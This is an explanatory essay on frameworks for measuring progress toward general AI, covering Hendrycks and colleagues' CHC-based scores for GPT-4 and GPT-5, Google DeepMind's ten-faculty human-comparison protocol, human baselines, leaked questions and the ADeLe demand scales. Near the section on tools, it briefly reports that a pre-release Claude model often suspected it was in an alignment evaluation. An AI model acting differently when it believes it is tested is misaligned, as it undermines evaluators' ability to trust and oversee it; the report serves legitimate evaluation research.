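| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
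| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, images and video 4, combinations of these 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, meaning 3, exact recall 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding invented facts 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, making images and video 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, music 1 | 0 | 6 |
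| Speed | Ten simple tasks, 1 each | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **100** | **27** | **57** |

Theory of mind means working out what other people know or believe. Adaptation means inferring a hidden sorting rule from feedback, then dropping it when the rule changes without warning.

Each of the ten corresponds to at least one broad CHC ability, and speed combines three. Some parts, including theory of mind, planning, adaptation and avoiding invented facts, have no stated CHC counterpart. The list is therefore a modified version of the human one, with additions for known weaknesses of AI.

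Ten of the 30 points that separate the two models come from vision and hearing, because the version of GPT-4 in the comparison could not handle images or sound. Another 13 come from mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples, but they do not fix a set of questions. They usually treat a high score on an existing dataset as necessary but not sufficient, because a system can do well on a dataset without mastering the task behind it. In some parts, a high score is enough if the system also passes checks for memorisation. For example, such a system earns both arithmetic points by scoring more than 95% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Evaluators can rephrase questions to catch memorised answers and switch to better tests as these appear. The definition should therefore last longer than any one dataset, though two evaluators may use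 different tests.

### From a puzzle to a score

The scheme scores induction, for instance, the ability to discover a rule from examples, using Raven's Progressive Matrices. Each puzzle is a grid of patterns with one missing, and the test-taker picks the pattern that completes it. Hendrycks and colleagues keep two private sets of these puzzles, so that models cannot have trained on them. Each set exists both as images and as descriptions in words, and each format is worth 2 points.

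For each format, the evaluator averages the system's percentile ranks among people on the two sets. The system gets 0 points if the average is below the 50th percentile, 1 point if it is at least the 50th but below the 90th, and 2 points if it is the 90th or higher.

Suppose a system scores in the 96th and 88th percentiles on the worded puzzles. Its average of 92 earns 2 points. On the image puzzles it scores in the 40th and 52nd percentiles, and its average of 46 earns none. The system therefore gets 2 of the 4 points for induction.

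GPT-5 also got 2 of 4, probably in the same way. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that models did worse than most people on the image version, but that the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher with text descriptions and beat most people. Adam Khoja, who co-authored the definition, and Laura Hiscott infer that the models are weaker at seeing the puzzle than at reasoning about it. GPT-5 also earned 2 points for deduction, 2 for theory of mind, 1 for planning and none for adaptation, so its total for on-the-spot reasoning was 7. The other nine abilities added 50, for an overall score of 57.

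The steps between scores are large. The invented system needs to gain only four percentiles on the image puzzles to earn another point, but then needs 40 more to earn the next. The rule for visual perception is coarser still. It awards 2 points for proficiency at one of five tasks, such as captioning a picture or noticing what is wrong with it, and 4 points for proficiency at all five, so a system that improves from one task to four earns no additional points.

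### GPT-5's zero for long-term memory

Long-term memory storage is the ability to learn something new and remember it. In a typical test, the system receives new material, goes through 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, and then has to recall the material in a new session without external tools such as internet search.

For associations, the system might learn the names that go with several faces, or learn a cipher and later apply it when given only its name. For meaning, it might answer questions about the plot of a new 3,000-word story. For exact recall, it might reproduce a phone number, a limerick or a circuit diagram.

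GPT-5 earned no points on any of the three parts. Khoja and Hiscott explain that developers freeze a model after training, so it learns nothing lasting from use and starts each session afresh. This differs from forgetting during a conversation, and GPT-5 received full marks for working memory with text.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider long-term memory storage perhaps the most serious gap in current systems. A system could score 90% overall with a zero for long-term storage, yet have a kind of amnesia that severely limits what it can do. Because a high total can hide such a weakness, they recommend publishing the whole capability profile with it. Other ways of averaging the ten scores are also meant to address this problem.

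### Workarounds that hide missing abilities

People who use GPT-5 may not notice this gap, because they can give the model a long document or the record of an earlier conversation to read again. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss two such workarounds, which they call "capability contortions", meaning that a strong ability is used to make up for a weak one.

A long context window can partly substitute for long-term memory. The context window is the amount of material a model can take into account at once, and Hendrycks and colleagues count it as working memory. Programmers often load a large collection of code into it so that the model need not remember the code from previous sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. A true long-term memory might instead be a small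 added module whose weights keep changing with experience.

A rough calculation supports the point about scale. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would read 480,000 words in two days and about 1.7 million in a week. A context window of a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) holds roughly 750,000 English words, enough for two days of this reading but not a week. Video would fill the window much sooner.

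The other workaround is to let the model look up facts on the internet. This reduces its mistakes, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it hides two weaknesses. The model cannot reliably retrieve what it learned in training, and it has no lasting memory of its own experiences that it can update. A search tool can be adapted to private documents, but they do not think finding facts in a database can replace learning.

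This argument conflicts with a central principle of Levels of AGI, that a system should be judged by what it can do, not how it does it. If a model reliably recalled last week's meeting by searching its own notes, most users would say it remembered the meeting. Hendrycks and colleagues' instructions do not specify whether notes a product saves automatically count as an external tool. They also allow search for questions about current affairs, which a model with frozen knowledge would otherwise fail.

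Banning tools helps evaluators find which part of a system is weak, much as a closed-book exam tests what students know without their notes. Testing the system with its usual tools is more informative about what the whole system can do. Evaluators could run the memory tests both ways. If the workarounds break down over weeks, the tests with tools would also show this, provided the delays were long enough.

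### GPT-5's remaining gaps

In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Khoja and Hiscott's figures from October 2025 give an idea of how far GPT-5 was from earning some of its missing points:

| Test | Earlier result | GPT-5 | Required by the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE, spatial reasoning (subset) | 43.8% (GPT-4o) | 70.8% | Above 80% |
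| MindCube, remembering a layout | 38.8% (GPT-4o) | 59.7% | Above 90% |
| SimpleQA, rate of invented answers | – | Above 30% | Below 5% |

The comparison is approximate, because the scheme requires the full SPACE test and a smaller version of MindCube. On IntPhys 2, which tests whether a model can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, the best models of the time did only slightly better than chance, while the scheme requires more than 85%. Anthropic's Claude models already invented answers far less often than GPT-5, so some of GPT-5's deficits were not general limits of the technology in 2025.

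Better on-the-spot reasoning would add little to GPT-5's total. A system earns the point for adaptation by making fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. A newer model that did this, reached the 90th percentile on Raven's puzzles in both formats, and matched GPT-5 on everything else would gain only 3 points, for a total of 60%. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so later advances there cannot raise the score. Most of its missing points are in memory, vision and hearing, so the scheme is much more sensitive to improvements in those abilities than to better reasoning.

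Khoja and Hiscott thought that long-term storage needed a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024, but that ordinary research and engineering would probably close GPT-5's other gaps. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A system that scores zero on long-term storage cannot score above 90% overall, so the forecast depends on solving at least part of that problem. In a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's essay, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast.

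### Whether a human list suits machines

CHC theory separates two abilities when people's scores on them vary separately, but those scores need not vary separately in machines. A language model learns facts, vocabulary and style from the same text, so its knowledge and its writing may improve together. Giving each of them 10 points would then partly count the same improvement twice. A machine can also have only part of what is a single ability in people, as when models could solve matrix puzzles in words but not in pictures.

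Hendrycks and colleagues do not assume that abilities correlate in AI as they do in people, for whom on-the-spot reasoning predicts performance on many other cognitive tests. They therefore weight all ten abilities equally and treat Raven's puzzles as a measure of abstract reasoning, not of overall intelligence. A common complaint about giving IQ tests to machines is that a simple program can do well on some of them and be useless at anything else. This scheme meets that complaint because such a program would earn few points.

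Even with equal weights, the score depends on how the list is divided. If reading and writing were two abilities worth 10 points each, GPT-5 would get full marks in both and score 67 out of 110, or 61%, without any change in what it can do. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and that the results depend on such choices.

Evidence from AI systems could help decide where the divisions belong. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that many AI capabilities correlate strongly with the amount of computation used in training. This suggests something like a general factor across models, but it may only be that developers with more computing power improve everything at once. The correlation does not support these ten divisions in particular.

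In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo draws on several lists used for people and for AI to identify 14 clusters of ability, chosen because an AI system may have some without the others. This is a better criterion for machines, but the resulting list cannot rely on the human evidence behind CHC. Google DeepMind researchers have since proposed their own list.

Scores for speed and working memory are also open to doubt. A model's speed depends partly on the chips it runs on, so a company could raise the model's score by buying better hardware. In the dual n-back test of working memory, a person follows a stream of images and a stream of sounds, and reports when an item matches the one two steps earlier. This is hard for people because they have to keep updating what they hold in mind. A model with the whole sequence in its context window may do the memory part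 easily and fail only because it misidentifies a sound. The test would then have poor construct validity as a measure of the model's memory.

Speed does matter in some work, such as conversation or operating a computer, so Hendrycks and colleagues count unnecessary "thinking" time against a system. The objection also has little effect on the totals. Without speed and working memory, GPT-4 would score 22 of 80 points (27.5%) and GPT-5 would score 50 of 80 (62.5%).

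Some critics think the list leaves out something important that most people have and GPT-5 lacks, but that nobody has yet defined precisely. *a bad definition of agi*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a model that made a requested change and then, when asked, said the change was a bad idea. The essay compares it to a hairdresser who gives you the haircut you asked for and then tells you it looks awful. Hendrycks and colleagues do test abilities in combination, such as the sight, hearing and working memory needed to understand a film. But none of their tasks clearly tests whether a system will raise doubts about an instruction before carrying it out. The example identifies a plausible gap, though a critic would have to turn it into a task before anyone could measure it.

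On their podcast in December 2025, Alex Hanna called the attempt to define and measure intelligence "a eugenic project at its root", and Emily Bender agreed. Intelligence tests have been used to rank groups of people, which is a good reason to be cautious about the word "intelligence" and about a single total score. But that history does not show that a particular task, such as recalling a story after two days, fails to measure what a machine can do. The criticism applies less to a profile of separately named abilities than to the overall score.

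### Judgement and language

Some points have a numerical threshold, but others depend on an evaluator's opinion. For example, a system earns 2 points if its speech sounds natural and not robotic, with no stated cut-off. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the descriptions and examples are clear enough for people to grade systems themselves, publish their own estimates and judge whether someone else's grading is reasonable. Still, a difference of a few points between two evaluators' totals may reflect how they grade rather than what the systems can do. The official score for GPT-5 has also changed, from 58% in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* to 57% in the current version of the paper.

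The choice of questions also affects whether a score reflects the ability being tested. In one example, the system watches the film *Avengers: Infinity War* and says whether a certain dwarf is taller than Rocket Raccoon and taller than Thor. Both answers are yes, so a system that cannot process video could guess them or infer them from written descriptions of the film. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their examples are only illustrations and that solving them does not prove mastery of the task. An evaluator would do better to use an unreleased film and questions that need more than a yes or no.

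The examples are also in English and often about the United States. The general knowledge section relies heavily on the Advanced Placement exams that American secondary-school students take, and English usage is worth 3 points. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adapting the tests to other languages and cultures. Some tasks, such as counting the letters in "raspberry" or judging whether "tref" rhymes with "gref", would need new versions rather than translations. To compare scores across languages, testers would also have to check that the new tasks were equally hard for speakers of each language.

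## Comparing a system with a sample of people

Many of the thresholds in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme are fixed scores on datasets, such as 95% on a set of school word problems, so a pass doesn't show how many people would have done as well. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind object that earlier attempts to measure progress toward AGI, including Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, lack robust comparisons with people and miss parts of human thinking. In March 2026 they proposed giving the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and a large sample of adults, then reporting what share of the sample each system outperforms on each of ten mental faculties. They have not yet applied the method to a real system, and the profiles in their paper are hypothetical.

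### The ten faculties

The list draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight faculties are basic, and two are composites that combine several of the others.

| Faculty | What it covers | Some of its parts |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in sensory information | Recognising objects, understanding speech |
| Generation | Producing outputs | Writing, speaking, operating a computer |
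| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignoring distractions, noticing sudden changes |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Learning from rewards, by practice, by watching others |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | Facts, past events, remembering to do something later |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Deduction, induction, analogy |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | Judging how likely an answer is to be right, noticing errors |
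| Executive functions | Directing behaviour towards a goal | Planning, resisting habits, switching between tasks |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding solutions in particular fields | Mathematics, everyday physics, scientific discovery |
| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting social information and responding suitably | Theory of mind, negotiation, persuasion |

Much of this list overlaps with the one that Hendrycks and colleagues based on CHC theory, but Burnell and colleagues treat attention, metacognition and social cognition as separate faculties. They do not treat speed as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they would still measure it on every kind of task. They also leave out creativity, whose quality is hard to judge objectively, and a system's propensities, such as its willingness to take risks.

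Like the Levels of AGI, the framework measures what a system can do, not how it does it. For memory, it measures how much the system retains, how accurately and for how long, whatever kind of storage it uses. Learning is a separate faculty from memory because either can fail without the other. A system may recall old facts but be unable to learn a correction, or it may learn the correction and forget it a week later.

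Some abilities have no exact human counterpart. Language models receive text directly as tokens, while people read it by sight or touch. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

They expect that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten faculties will fail at some real tasks that most people can do. For example, a system that can't plan would probably struggle with long tasks. They present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that researchers still need to test how each faculty relates to practical work.

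### From test results to a profile

In the first stage of the protocol, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Each set should include tasks that isolate the faculty, so that testers can tell what caused a failure. The tasks should range from easy to hard for people and use several formats, because a system may do unusually well or badly on one format, such as multiple choice. The testers keep the questions private, and an independent organisation audits the tasks and the results.

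In the second stage, many people do the same tasks with the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States). They want the sample to capture the full range of human ability, but they limit it to these adults because they also want to know how systems will cope with real situations, which often require knowledge people gain in adulthood and through schooling.

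In the third stage, the testers turn the results into a capability profile. They calculate a score on each faculty for every person and for the system, either by combining the task results directly or by fitting a statistical model such as the success curve. They then count how many people the system beats on each faculty. If a system beats 410 of 500 people on reasoning and 190 on attention, it is at the 82nd percentile for reasoning and the 38th for attention.

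Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles:

1. The system is below the human median on at least one faculty. It has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real situations.
2. The system is above the median on all ten. It will probably do well in many real situations.
3. The system is at the 99th percentile on all ten. It can match almost anyone in the sample on any faculty.

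Burnell and colleagues' chart of the third profile shows a system that beats the best person in the sample on every faculty. In the text, they prefer the less strict 99th percentile because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. Even for a system that scored this high, they would want further checks before drawing conclusions, since no practical sample captures everything people can do.

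The second profile is harder to achieve than the word "median" suggests, because most people don't have it either. If people's scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. But the scores would probably correlate. If they followed bell curves and every pair correlated at 0.5, the figure would be one person in 11, and the other ten people would have the first profile. Burnell and colleagues write that a system which lags behind people on any faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. That seems too strong if "lags" means only falling below the median, since the same rule would disqualify most of the sample. The claim is more reasonable for a system at the 2nd percentile for learning, and the profile would show a gap that large.

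In specialised subjects, however, a system can easily outperform most of the sample, because the sample isn't limited to skilled people as it is in the Levels of AGI. Medical knowledge comes under memory, for example, so a system could outperform 99% of the sample in medicine and still know less than an ordinary doctor.

### Uncertainty in the percentiles

Burnell and colleagues want testers to report the uncertainty of every score, and they name three main sources of uncertainty. Poorly written or repetitive tasks reveal little about a system. A test may lack construct validity, for instance because it doesn't isolate the faculty it is meant to measure or because its questions have leaked. A system may also give very different results when it repeats the same task.

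Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, including Burnell, measured that last problem in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), using simple questions such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in families of four closely related versions. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on single attempts. When a model had to get every version in a family right on repeated attempts, those five passed an average of 85.8% of families.

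A drop of this kind is to be expected. If mistakes were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would have a 0.97^4, or about 89%, chance of answering all four versions correctly, even if it tried each only once. But the errors were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of the errors and miscounted objects 23%. A profile of average scores alone would not distinguish a model that always fails a few questions from one that occasionally fails many.

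The size of the human sample also matters. If a system outperforms a share P of the population, the standard error of the share measured in a random sample of n people is

SE = √(P(1 − P) / n)

Suppose a system outperforms 55% of the population on every faculty. With 100 people in the sample, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the system has roughly a 16% chance of appearing below the median on any one faculty. If the errors on the ten faculties are independent, it has about an 82% chance of appearing below the median on at least one. The testers would then probably give the system the first profile when the second is correct. With 400 people, the chance of this error falls to about 20%.

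Another reason the 99th percentile requires a large sample is that a random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of containing nobody from the top 1% of the population. Testers need about 300 people to reduce that chance to 5%, and even then they might have only one or two people from the top 1% to compare with the system.

### The Kaggle competition

Burnell and colleagues thought existing tests were insufficient for their protocol, partly because many were public. The gaps were largest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. On 17 March 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a website that runs data-science competitions, invited people to design tests of these five faculties. Burnell and colleagues announced a $200,000 prize fund, with two $10,000 prizes for each faculty and four $25,000 grand prizes for the best entries overall. Entries closed on 16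 April.

The organisers announced the results on 1 June, according to *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech. One grand prize went to Eros GenAI for GAUGE, which tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The piece also repeats complaints from the discussion site Hacker News that another winning entry was "blatant AI slop", but it does not name the entry or examine its contents, so the complaint is unconfirmed. Even a test written by AI could be good if it measures the faculty well.

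Turn Bench, a set of simple games, won a prize for executive functions. zxsimon describes how the winning pair designed it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the Farm Games, a player gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes, and the player may need a new strategy. In the Battle Games, the player's three creatures fight three others, and the player must discover which creatures are strong against which. In some versions, these strengths change during the game. Turn Bench has eight versions in all, with 100 scenarios for each evaluation run.

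The game records show how models lost. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, spent five days of game time on a farm it could no longer finish before the deadline. It wrote that this was a critical mistake, then kept building. Qwen3-30B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, found an ideal match-up on its third turn but kept testing worse ones until around turn 13. When the strengths then reversed, it didn't explore again.

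These failures may not all reflect poor executive function, because the games also test other abilities. Some models lost the Farm Games because they reasoned badly at the start, before the goal had changed. A total score doesn't distinguish these models from ones that couldn't change their plans, so testers would have to examine where each game went wrong. To save computing costs, the software awards a win in the Farm Games as soon as a model switches to the right strategy. Models that switched almost always went on to win, but the few that made a later mistake still get credit for a win.

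Turn Bench also lacks the human sample that the framework calls for. Its five human testers all found the Battle Games easy, which is useful evidence that people can play them but can't place a model at a percentile. zxsimon also doubts that success in the games predicts success at practical work, because little evidence links language models' test results to their performance at work, though decades of research do this for people.

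As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a profile of a real system that covers all ten faculties and uses the proposed sample. Morris, Altman and colleagues compared Gemini models with people on only two tasks. Humanity's First Exam reports how reliably models answer questions, not the share of people they outperform. The competition produced candidate tests for half of the faculties, but researchers still have to recruit and test people, which is the larger job.

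### The quality of human samples

Many developers of AI tests publish no human results. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports an audit of 101 benchmarks in VLMEvalKit, a software collection for testing models that handle images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and 47 of those gave it as a number. Just one stated a time limit for the people who took the test, and just one gave their screen resolution. Someone who glances at a small picture for five seconds will miss details they would find in a minute on a large screen. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a model outperformed people or the test put the people at a disadvantage.

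A small sample makes even a well-described baseline uncertain. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday problems, on which nine people averaged 83.7%. If their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval for the average would run from about 76% to 91%. The SimpleBench team once wrote that people outperformed every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but has since crossed out the statement. The 1.8-point difference was too small to support it unless the nine people's scores were very similar.

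Some researchers borrow human results from older studies. *CogArena* (2026) tests AI agents on ten tasks based on psychology experiments. Its numerical comparisons use 31 human baselines: 24 from the original participants' data, three from published statistics and four from targets that its authors set themselves. None comes from people who did the new versions of the tasks. This matters in the visual recognition task, where the images are probably easier than the photographs in the original study. People would likely score higher on the new version, so the old baseline probably makes the agents look better than they are. The authors plan to collect new human data for all ten tasks.

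Another mistake is to confuse what a group of people can do with what a typical person can do. For ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, and the study established that people with no prior training can solve all of them (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* quotes the organisers' rule that at least two people had to solve a puzzle within two attempts. It also reports a human average of 60%, though it isn't clear which puzzles that figure covers.

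These results are compatible, because the rule lets through puzzles that most people fail. Suppose nine people try a puzzle that only 30% of the population can solve. The probability that at least two of them succeed is

1 − 0.7^9 − 9 × 0.3 × 0.7^8 ≈ 0.80

So the puzzle has an 80% chance of meeting the rule, even though seven in ten people would get it wrong. A system that solves 70% of such puzzles would fall short of the "solvable by humans" standard but still beat the average person. The rule removes impossible puzzles, as intended, but calculating the system's percentile requires each person's score.

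According to the same post, the testers may not have been representative, because the organisers elsewhere seem to describe them as "STEM professionals". In a separate study of the earlier ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, also cited in the post, 1,729 people recruited online averaged 76% on the training set and 64% on the public evaluation set. Ten people were assigned to each evaluation puzzle, and at least one of them solved it in 99% of cases. That sample is large enough to estimate percentiles fairly precisely, but people who do paid tasks online may differ from the general population in education, age or motivation.

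Better reporting would expose many of these problems, though it wouldn't make a sample representative. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, developers should state how many people took a test, what resources they could use and how the human test differed from the model's. If developers call the participants experts, they should name the field. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

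The framework calls for a demographically representative sample but doesn't specify which population it should represent. A sample of Americans and a sample of the world's adults would differ in language, schooling and general knowledge, so the same system could have a different percentile against each. Testers therefore need to state which population they used.

### Leaked questions and unsuitable tasks

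Even a modest leak can change a percentile a great deal. If a model saw a share c of the questions in training and gets all of those right, its expected score is

observed score = c + (1 − c) × s

where s is its score on new questions. Suppose s is 55% and a fifth of the test has leaked. The observed score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.64, or 64%. If people average 55% with a standard deviation of 10 points and their scores follow a bell curve, this moves the model from the 50th percentile to the 82nd without any improvement in ability.

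Keeping questions private is the main protection against models seeing them in advance. Google DeepMind publishes 112 of the questions in Humanity's First Exam and keeps the other 432 private, and Rojas reports that models have no internet access during the test. The private questions could still leak, because a model that runs on its developer's computers has to receive them there, and a large human study shows them to hundreds of people. Private questions are also harder for outsiders to criticise, which is one reason the framework calls for an independent audit. Testers would still need new questions from time to time and would have to check that they were as difficult as the old ones.

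A private test can still measure the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading conferences, examined how language-model benchmarks address construct validity. It warns that weak links between tasks and the abilities they are meant to measure can lead to poorly supported scientific claims and misguided policy, and it calls for better reporting and provides a checklist for designers. Designers of tests for the ten faculties would need to show, for example, that a low score on an attention task doesn't come from poor eyesight or difficult instructions. Rating each question by the abilities it requires is one way to check.

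Even when a system is compared with people, a task can partly measure an ability it wasn't meant to test. If an attention task uses very small print, people with good eyesight will do better on it, and so will systems with good vision. The resulting percentile may be accurate, but it will partly measure perception. Several tasks with different formats give better evidence, because the same irrelevant difficulty is less likely to affect all of them.

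### Tools and surrounding software

Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, rather than the model alone. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and the parts may be impossible to separate. Even where testers can isolate the model, its results won't show how the system performs in use. Burnell and colleagues add that the human brain also has specialised parts, and nobody tests those separately to measure how well a person thinks.

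One drawback they acknowledge is that the same model then appears more intelligent with better software around it. This is like saying a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The effect can be large. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. A profile should therefore name the model, its instructions and its tools, since another product with the same model could have a different profile.

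Tools can also change what a task measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues want testers to decide separately for each task whether to allow tools, and at a minimum to give people the same tools as the system. That makes the comparison fairer, but the test still measures search rather than memory. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem in their long-term memory tests by banning external tools.

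A system and a sample of people may benefit unequally from the same tool. Suppose a task is to sort a long list of figures, and both the system and the people may write a program to do it. Most people in the sample can't program, so they gain almost nothing, while the system finishes in seconds. When a tool makes this much difference, testers could publish results with and without it.

Because results also depend on the prompt, zxsimon suggests reporting the range of results over many prompts. If testers tried twenty prompts on the system and reported only the best result, people who had read a single set of instructions would be at a disadvantage. To keep the conditions equal, testers could use practice questions to choose a prompt, then use it once on the real test. They would also let people practice before taking the test.

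A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

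## Grading tasks by the abilities they demand

To tell why a system fails a question, testers need to know which abilities the question requires. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) therefore rate each question on 18 scales before they grade any model. Each rating, called a demand level, is how much of a given ability or kind of knowledge the question requires. A model's ability on that scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. They call their collection of 16,108 rated questions ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published a revised version under the same title in *Nature*, with a long supplement.

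Because questions and models are rated on the same scales, testers can compare them directly. In the paper's illustration, a model has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is two levels too low, and its strength in the third doesn't make up for this.

### The eighteen scales

The scales adapt a list of general abilities by Hernández-Orallo, who co-wrote the study, and add knowledge of different subjects.

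| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Abilities (11) | Attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, learning and abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Natural sciences, social sciences and humanities, formal sciences such as mathematics, applied sciences and professions, everyday life |
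| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality, volume |

Atypicality is how unlikely a question is to have appeared in textbooks, tests or on the internet, where a model could have memorised the answer. Volume depends on how long a fully competent person would need to read and complete the task. Suppose a test asks for ten simple additions and gives credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each sum right 95% of the time would pass only 0.95^10, or about 60%, of such tests, even though the individual sums are no harder. For each question, Zhou and colleagues also record the chance that a guess would be wrong.

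A written rubric defines the levels of each scale, from 0 to 5+, and gives three examples for each level. The rubric for natural-science knowledge follows the stages of schooling:

| Level | Knowledge required | One of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Calculating the cost of groceries |
| 1 | Elementary school | Living things need food, water and air |
| 2 | Middle school | The water cycle |
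| 3 | High school | Newton's three laws of motion |
| 4 | Undergraduate | Molecular orbital theory |
| 5+ | Graduate or beyond | String theory |

Not every example is well placed. In the rubric for formal sciences, the properties of basic shapes appear at both level 1 and level 3.

To make level 3 in logic comparable with level 3 in history, Zhou and colleagues tie the levels to how many people could answer. Their rule of thumb is that about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l, which means one in 10 at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. More formally, a question's level is the lowest l for which

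1 − (1 − q)^(10^l) ≥ 0.95

where q is the share of people who can answer it. The left side is the chance that a random group of 10^l people includes at least one who can. (The paper has "highest" instead of "lowest", but a larger group always has a better chance, so there would be no highest level.) Level 3 then covers questions that between about 0.3% and 3% of people can answer.

These shares come from education statistics and the researchers' judgement, not from testing people on the questions. They are hard to reconcile with the schooling levels. In many countries, far more than 3% of adults have finished high school, and it would be surprising if so few of them could answer a question about Newton's laws. The levels probably put questions in roughly the right order, but their link to human ability is uncertain.

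Zhou and colleagues also argue that the scales have a true zero, so that a question at level 4 demands twice as much as one at level 2. That claim seems too strong. By their own rule of thumb, one person in 1,000 can answer the level 4 question and one in 10 can answer the level 2 question. Those proportions don't show that the level 4 question is twice as demanding, and at best the levels are evenly spaced.

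### A language model as the rater

The questions come from 20 existing benchmarks, divided into 63 tasks such as organic chemistry problems, law-school admission tests and questions about the order of events. Zhou and colleagues chose benchmarks on which models of GPT-4's class scored below 75%, and they required answers that a machine could mark as right or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated each question against each rubric, reasoning step by step before choosing a whole number from 0 to 5. It gave each of the 16,108 questions 18 ratings, or 289,944 in total, far more than people could produce at a reasonable cost.

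GPT-4o also helped to clean the collection, which began with 21,996 questions. The researchers removed the questions it rated worst for accuracy of the answer key, objectivity or clarity, and those on which two grading models disagreed. A reviewer checked 50 questions whose answer keys GPT-4o considered wrong. The reviewer agreed with GPT-4o in 32% of cases, disagreed in 6% and could not tell in 62%. Some of the removed questions may therefore have been sound but very hard, which matters because the collection has few questions at the top levels.

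To check the ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 900 questions, 50 for each scale, with three people on each question. They measured agreement with the index

r = 1 − s² / s²_random

where s² is the variance of the ratings and s²_random is the variance that would result if raters chose levels at random. With six levels, s²_random is 35/12, or about 2.9, so ratings of 3, 3 and 4 give an index of 0.89. Researchers usually regard 0.7 as good.

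| Comparison | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with one another, before discussion | 0.83 | 0.70 (social sciences) | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o with the people's agreed ratings | 0.86 | 0.75 (applied sciences) | 0.94 |

So GPT-4o agreed with the group about as well as the group's members had agreed with one another. But the index can be high even when raters differ substantially. Two raters who are always one level apart would still get 0.83, although one level is supposed to mean a tenfold difference in how many people can answer. All five raters also belonged to the team that developed the rubrics, so outsiders might agree less.

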